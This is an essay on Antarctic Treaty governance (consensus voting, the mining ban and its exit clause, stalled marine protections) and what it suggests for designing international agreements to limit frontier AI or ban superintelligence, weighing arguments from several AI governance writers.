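Three quarters of 26 is 19.5, so seven of the 1991 group could stop a conference from adopting a change. Bringing a change into force would be harder, because all 26 would have to ratify it. Bulgaria, Czechia and Ukraine, which gained their votes later, could not block it at that stage. Three quarters of all consultative parties would also have to ratify, but this would make no difference unless their number reached 35, when 27 ratifications would be required.

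A conference also could not change the mining ban in Article 7 without including a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. That regime must protect the positions on sovereignty that Article IV preserves.

Suppose that a conference adopted a new mining regime in 2048, and 25 of the 26 original voters ratified it but Australia refused. The regime would not enter into force. Three years after its adoption, though, any party could give notice to leave the protocol, and the ban would stop binding that party two years later, in 2053 at the earliest. The United States had insisted on this way out in 1991, when it refused to sign a draft that would have let a single state keep the ban in place indefinitely.

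A state acting alone could not use the exit, because at least 20 of the original 26 would first have to support a change.

### How consensus works now

The consensus rule now blocks a good deal of environmental protection. Some of the clearest cases come from the commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean under a 1980 convention, which also decides by consensus. In 2016 it created a protected area of 1.55 million square kilometres in the Ross Sea, but Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reported that it had failed to agree on another for the tenth year in a row.

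*Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates* (Hong, 2025) describes China and Russia as the main opponents. China cites gaps in the data and an unfair distribution of costs, while Russia also sees a threat to its rights and future access to resources. In 2024 the two countries blocked renewal of a rule that spread the catch of krill, the small crustaceans at the base of the food web, across a wide area. The rule lapsed, and at the next treaty meeting several parties complained that the catch was the highest in decades (Daily Maverick, 2026).

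The parties still adopt non-binding texts, such as a declaration on climate change in 2023 and voluntary guidelines for tourists in 2025. In *Measuring the performance of Antarctic Treaty decision-making*, Gardiner, Gilbert and colleagues (2024) found a broad shift from binding rules towards voluntary ones, which they connect to the growth in voting members from 12 to 29. Each new voting member adds a possible veto, but enlargement since 1985 cannot explain the obstruction by Russia, which inherited the Soviet Union's founding seat, or by China, which gained its vote that year.

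The May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima followed the same pattern. An overwhelming majority wanted to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species because sea ice loss threatens it with extinction. China and Russia opposed the listing, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records that the parties did create two small protected areas, revised the plans for thirteen more, and agreed to keep working on rules for tourism. They also welcomed a report on American inspections of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations that January.

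Canada, Belarus and Türkiye all failed to gain a vote at the Hiroshima meeting. Daily Maverick reports that Ukraine has blocked Belarus, which supported Russia's invasion, while China and Russia have blocked Canada. The official record of the 2024 meeting lists weak research as a reason in both cases, and "current political circumstances" as a second reason for Belarus. Shibata considers the legal case for the second reason extremely tenuous. He worries that voting countries could later reject an applicant over its human rights record, a test that no existing voting country, including Russia, has to pass.

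Antarctic diplomacy used to be better insulated from war. The Lowy Institute (2026) notes that Britain and Argentina kept working within the treaty while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. But the system has become more open in one respect. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that critics had complained about secrecy since the 1980s, and that the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out within a month.

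### Should a few leading states start an AI agreement?

Most proposals for limiting AI assume that a limited group of states should act first. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign first and press other states to follow.

The Antarctic Treaty is an encouraging precedent for starting with a small group. Twelve states with research programmes in Antarctica made an agreement that has lasted more than sixty years, and most of the states that now vote on decisions under it joined later. If the founders had waited for the whole UN to agree, they might have had no treaty by 1961. A small group of AI powers could also avoid giving a veto to states with little at stake, but the United States and China would each still have one, because an agreement that left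 out either country would not limit much.

The Antarctic Treaty's condition for voting would be a bad one for an AI agreement to copy, though. A government that wants a vote under the treaty has to do research in Antarctica, which the treaty exists to encourage. If an AI agreement required substantial frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose models), governments would have a reason to build the very systems it was trying to limit. It would be safer to give votes to states that accept the limits and open their data centres to inspectors, or that contribute to safety research.

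The founders of an AI agreement would also find it harder to answer a challenge like Malaysia's. Britain could say that the Antarctic rules mostly restricted the states that made them. An AI agreement that controlled chip sales would also restrict outsiders, who would share the danger if the founders got the limits wrong. Admitting India and Brazil helped to quiet the protests in the 1980s, but it took a public campaign to show the members how exposed they were. An AI agreement could state from the start how new states would gain a vote.

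### How should an AI agreement change or end?

Finke starts from a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model and asks when the parties should raise it. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveys sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has done its job. The Madrid Protocol, which he does not discuss, comes closer, because it keeps the mining ban until there is an agreed way to judge whether mining is acceptable.

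A good condition for raising the cap would track the real level of risk and be easy for everyone to verify, but those aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check, but AI companies could spend the final months preparing to race ahead. Several years without an AI disaster would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the risk more directly, but governments might not accept its verdict.

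Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Four months is roughly how long it took to build the fastest frontier data centre so far. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice.

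This plan is vulnerable to deadlock. When decisions require consensus, states can end a rule that needs renewing by refusing to renew it, as two did with the Antarctic krill rule. The mining ban needs no renewal, so a state that refuses to agree to a change helps to keep it. Under Finke's terms, a government that wanted to escape the cap could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to run out.

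The cap could instead stay in force until the parties agreed on conditions for raising it. Governments would probably demand a way out in return, as the United States did in 1991 over Antarctic mining, an industry that did not yet exist and whose potential gains were far smaller than those from AI. AI is also changing much too fast to wait fifty years for a review.

The length of the notice period depends partly on who has joined. Finke wants a quick exit mainly because a state outside the agreement might catch up with those inside it. If no such state existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. A small founding group would therefore need an easier exit than a large one, unless it could keep the necessary chips away from everyone else.

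## The argument from Antarctica to AI, and the objections

Writers on AI have mentioned the Antarctic Treaty for several purposes, and only some writers use it as evidence that rivals would agree to limit AI. Even if the treaty were poor evidence for that, an AI agreement could borrow a voting rule or an exit clause from it.

### Who cites the treaty, and for what

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed possible models for new AI bodies, including 24 promising examples that other writers had rarely explored. One is the Committee for Environmental Protection, which advises the Antarctic parties under the Madrid Protocol. Maas and Villalobos think it is worth exploring as a model for scientific advice because it combines building scientific consensus with managing risk. Their suggestion concerns the design of an advisory body and doesn't depend on whether rivals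 would agree to limit AI.

The committee's most concrete job is to review large projects before they start. A government planning a new station, or anything else likely to have more than a minor or transitory impact, must circulate a draft environmental evaluation at least 120 days before the parties' annual meeting. The committee examines the draft and advises the meeting. The government may not make its final decision until the parties have had a chance to consider the draft, but it can't be made to wait more than 15 months, and nobody can veto the project.

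An AI committee could review the risk assessment for a large training run in the same way. The review would warn governments of a rival's plans but give them no power to block those plans. The committee would also need access to information that AI developers prefer to keep private. Critics cited in *International AI Institutions* point out that researchers on digital technology often lack access to data, and that scientists agree less about some AI risks than about climate change.

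In *The AI Military Race*, Garcia proposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Her publisher lists Antarctica among the examples of cooperation she draws on, along with the Arctic, the oceans, outer space, the ozone layer and several weapons bans. According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, she looks for what such efforts have in common.

One advocate of a treaty against superintelligence criticizes many proposed AI treaties for leaving the main danger alone, as the Antarctic Treaty did. That treaty kept nuclear tests and waste out of Antarctica but did nothing about the superpowers' arsenals. On this view, a ban on some uses of AI might be just as worthwhile and still do nothing to prevent a global catastrophe.

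Verity Harding, then a researcher at DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, argued for the Outer Space Treaty as a model instead. According to Quartz, she was impressed that Cold War rivals had agreed on it at a time at least as dangerous as the present. She also admired its modest scope, since governments had settled what they could agree on before anyone landed on the Moon. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation replied that any such rules would go out of date, so AI also needed a body to revise them. He added that algorithms, unlike the rockets of the 1960s, were already everywhere.

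The space treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and neither superpower had placed either there. It did not restrict the spy satellites that both had used for years or the ballistic missiles that pass through space. That probably made it much easier to sign.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument from Antarctica has three premises:

1. Rivals agreed to limit activities in Antarctica before those activities had become established.
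2. Their agreement, and not just a lack of interest, kept the continent peaceful.
3. AI resembles Antarctica in the respects that made the agreement possible and effective.

If all three are true, rivals could probably agree on early limits for AI, and the limits would probably work. A precedent is better evidence that rivals could agree than that the limits would work. Scher and colleagues write that the precedents for their draft treaty show that governments can take such measures, but don't guarantee that the measures would succeed with AI.

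A precedent can also be useful without closely resembling the case of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some used a failed policy as a warning. Others pointed to radical plans that governments had once taken seriously, which makes it easier to discuss radical plans now. The Antarctic Treaty could help in the second way even if the third premise were false.

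### What counts as early

A limit on an activity can come before anyone does it, before armed forces do it, or before companies make money from it. The table compares several early limits with a proposed ban on superintelligence.

| Limit | Already under way | Not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in Antarctica, 1959 | Nuclear tests elsewhere | Any nuclear explosion in Antarctica |
| Military activity in Antarctica, 1959 | Military expeditions | Permanent military bases |
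| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Military satellites | Nuclear weapons stationed in orbit |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Geological research | Commercial mining |
| Blinding laser weapons, 1995 | Development of the weapons | Their use in war |
| Superintelligence (proposed) | Military and commercial use of weaker AI | Superintelligence itself |

Limits on today's AI would be late by any of these standards. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* points to AI's growing role in choosing targets in Ukraine and Gaza, and to the lack of global controls on autonomous weapons. Companies already sell AI all over the world. The Antarctic Treaty stopped some things governments had been doing, such as military manoeuvres, but no army had come to depend on them. Only a ban on systems that nobody has built could be early in the way the mining ban was.

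### Was agreement easy because Antarctica was worth little?

The first premise is true, at least for nuclear explosions and permanent bases. But the governments gave up little that they wanted in 1959. Acting early had not helped much in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how to control nuclear weapons, which they wanted much more. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, and it had few. It presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the works that Hatz reviewed concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

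A defender of the precedent can reply that nobody knew what Antarctica would be worth. Dulles was thinking decades ahead when he compared Antarctica with Alaska, so his government was giving up an option of unknown value. The value of superintelligence is unknown too, but many people expect it to be enormous. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls AI disarmament a nonstarter because countries would miss out on faster science, cures for diseases and immense wealth.

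A large prize matters less if the race for it could kill the winner. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrates this with a race between two countries. Suppose one government puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose it also assigns a value of 1 to a world it leads, 0 to extinction, and *m* to a world that neither side dominates.

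If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9*m*, so holding back is better whenever *m* is above about 0.56. If the rival rushes, holding back leaves only a 40% chance of surviving, in a world that the rival leads, so the government would rather rush too. Each side's best choice is to do what the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, rushing is better whatever the other side does.

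The Antarctic powers were in a similar position, because each was content to do without bases as long as the others did, and the treaty gave them some assurance that the others would. With AI, much depends on what leaders believe about the danger. If the government in the example thought that rushing carried a 5% risk of extinction and mutual restraint a 1% risk, it would hold back only if *m* were above 0.96. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless. The Antarctic powers needed only to fear one another's bases, which didn't require them to accept a contested theory about a future technology.

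### Did the treaty keep the peace?

Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace* calls the treaty an unprecedented guarantee of peace and stability. The evidence for this is strongest for Argentina and Britain, which clashed in Antarctica before the treaty but kept working together under it during the Falklands War. Lack of interest in the continent can't easily explain their cooperation. The evidence is weaker for the superpowers, because Admiral Burke already doubted that Antarctic bases were practical, well before anyone signed a ban on them.

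Maas warns against taking this scepticism too far in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He lists many technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. He argues that people forget weapons nobody built, or assume they would never have worked, and so underestimate how often governments hold back. The absence of Antarctic bases could mislead people in the same way. But Burke's doubts came before the treaty, so they can't come from hindsight.

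Other early bans suggest that whether a ban lasts depends heavily on how useful the banned activity is. *AI and Arms Control*, a report from the American think tank CNAS (2022), describes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's finding that countries resist banning weapons that have proved useful or that offer the only way to achieve some goal. The report says that the ban on blinding lasers has worked remarkably well, and armies have many other ways to disable a soldier. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft for five years. Several major powers refused to join when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities from the air. These few cases suggest that signing a ban early does not protect it once the banned activity becomes valuable.

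### How AI differs

AI is already valuable. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares it with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments agreed to restrict in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company's shares, but AI is clearly the far larger industry. Scher adds that more powerful AI tends to be both more useful and more dangerous, so it is hard to ban dangerous AI without losing its benefits.

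Maas identifies features that seem to have helped past restraint: years of work toward an uncertain payoff with nothing to sell in the meantime, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thinks they are absent or weaker in AI. Antarctic mining had at least two of them by 1989. A mining company would have had to spend heavily for years before selling anything, and environmental campaigns had turned many people against the idea. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next.

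**Private developers.** Governments ran the Antarctic stations in 1959 and could order their staff to comply. Scher notes that private companies develop most frontier AI, unlike nuclear weapons. The objection is weaker than it looks, because governments can apply a treaty to companies through national law, as they did with the makers of CFCs. Carlsmith is also more optimistic about regulation within countries than between them. Still, AI companies have much more money to fight a treaty than any would-be Antarctic miner had.

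Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a treaty signed after a dangerous model leaked might come too late. But new frontier models still need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Scher tentatively estimates that about three factories make the main processing component for all of these chips. Watching those factories would help governments limit new models but not recall old ones.

**Speed.** Technical limits go out of date quickly. Maas's *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* notes that the United States revised its threshold for a "supercomputer" six times in under a decade. The threshold rose more than 400-fold, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. The Antarctic parties, by contrast, could spend six years negotiating a mining convention because nobody was waiting to mine.

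**Politics.** Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that the United States no longer makes even the minor concessions to allies that it made during the Cold War to advance a wider agenda. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* replies that states have recently agreed to treaties on cybercrime and ocean conservation. These agreements show that treaties are still possible, but neither required a great power to give up a technology it considered vital.

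States could also start without the great powers. Uppsala University (2026) recommends this for autonomous weapons, because the states most active in developing them are blocking talks that require consensus. It cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which has 111 signatories and has made those weapons more damaging to a user's reputation. That approach would do much less to stop superintelligence, since the countries most likely to build it could stay out.

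### Could a ban on superintelligence still be early?

Supporters of a ban can accept that AI is already valuable and reply that superintelligence does not exist yet. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his colleagues work, makes this distinction. Nuclear non-proliferation restricts the spread of weapons that some states already have, whereas MIRI's proposed agreement would stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for preventing a dangerous new technology.

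They also explain why their ban has to go further than the laser agreement, which doesn't try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, so their draft prohibits work that materially advances towards it. The draft limits new training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, which leading developers passed years ago, and further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

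The ban would therefore come before superintelligence exists, but after companies have begun the work they would have to stop. The Antarctic mining ban closed no mines. It would be a closer parallel if it had also shut down mines in Australia and Chile because their methods might one day work under the ice.

MIRI answers that a serious enough threat can justify great expense and bring enemies together. Its main examples are wartime coalitions, such as the alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It admits that the threat from AI is less clear and doesn't come from a hostile state. But if fear of a common danger is what would persuade governments to give up something valuable, the wartime alliance is a better precedent than Antarctica, where they gave up little.

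### What later treaties took from Antarctica

Governments have already tried to apply the Antarctic example elsewhere. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, found that the United States at first justified arms control there as an isolated measure, but various officials involved in the negotiations, and the public, soon saw its potential for other places. Later arms control efforts drew broadly on the treaty, but differences between regions limited how many of its specific rules they could adapt.

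After the Antarctic Treaty, other agreements banned nuclear weapons from Latin America in 1967 and from the seabed in 1971. But no treaty has demilitarised the Arctic, although people were discussing disarmament there by 1964. The Arctic has a similar climate to Antarctica, but it lies on the shortest routes between the United States and Russia, and both countries' submarines operate under its ice. If the Antarctic rules were hard to transfer to another cold place with the same two rivals, they are unlikely to transfer to AI without major changes.

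### A framework convention for AI

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas criticise proposals for AI institutions that rely on light analogies, because these can lead governments to copy unsuitable models. In their earlier review, they warned that analogies with decades-old organisations often underestimate how much global governance has changed. The United States, for instance, has moved towards non-binding agreements.

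Some writers look instead at framework conventions, which set general duties first and leave the details to later protocols. Such a treaty usually states shared aims, commits its members to broad measures and sets up regular meetings to negotiate the rest. Governments that disagree with one another find it easier to join, and they can wait for better evidence before setting detailed rules.

Agreeing on a general convention first and leaving specific commitments to later protocols can delay those commitments. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the UN climate convention, though the Montreal Protocol followed its parent convention by only about four months. Some governments may also join the convention and then refuse the protocols.

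Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid, with precise duties where governments already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by regulating transport in detail while leaving liability to a later protocol. Their AI convention would immediately ban some dangerous systems and start verification. It would also list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and could make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance.

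In his later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Maas is more comfortable with a patchwork of institutions. Rayón-Viña (2026) reports in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* that Maas considers a patchwork more realistic than one central body and better able to adapt to fast-changing technology. Critics worry that powerful states would choose whichever forum suited them.

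Villalobos and Maas don't discuss the Antarctic Treaty, but it developed much as their hybrid would. It began with a few precise bans and left other subjects to later meetings, and the Madrid Protocol followed 32 years later. The treaty didn't oblige its parties to negotiate about minerals, and the delay did little harm because nobody was mining. AI companies would keep building AI systems while governments negotiated, so the deadlines Villalobos and Maas suggest would matter much more than in Antarctica.
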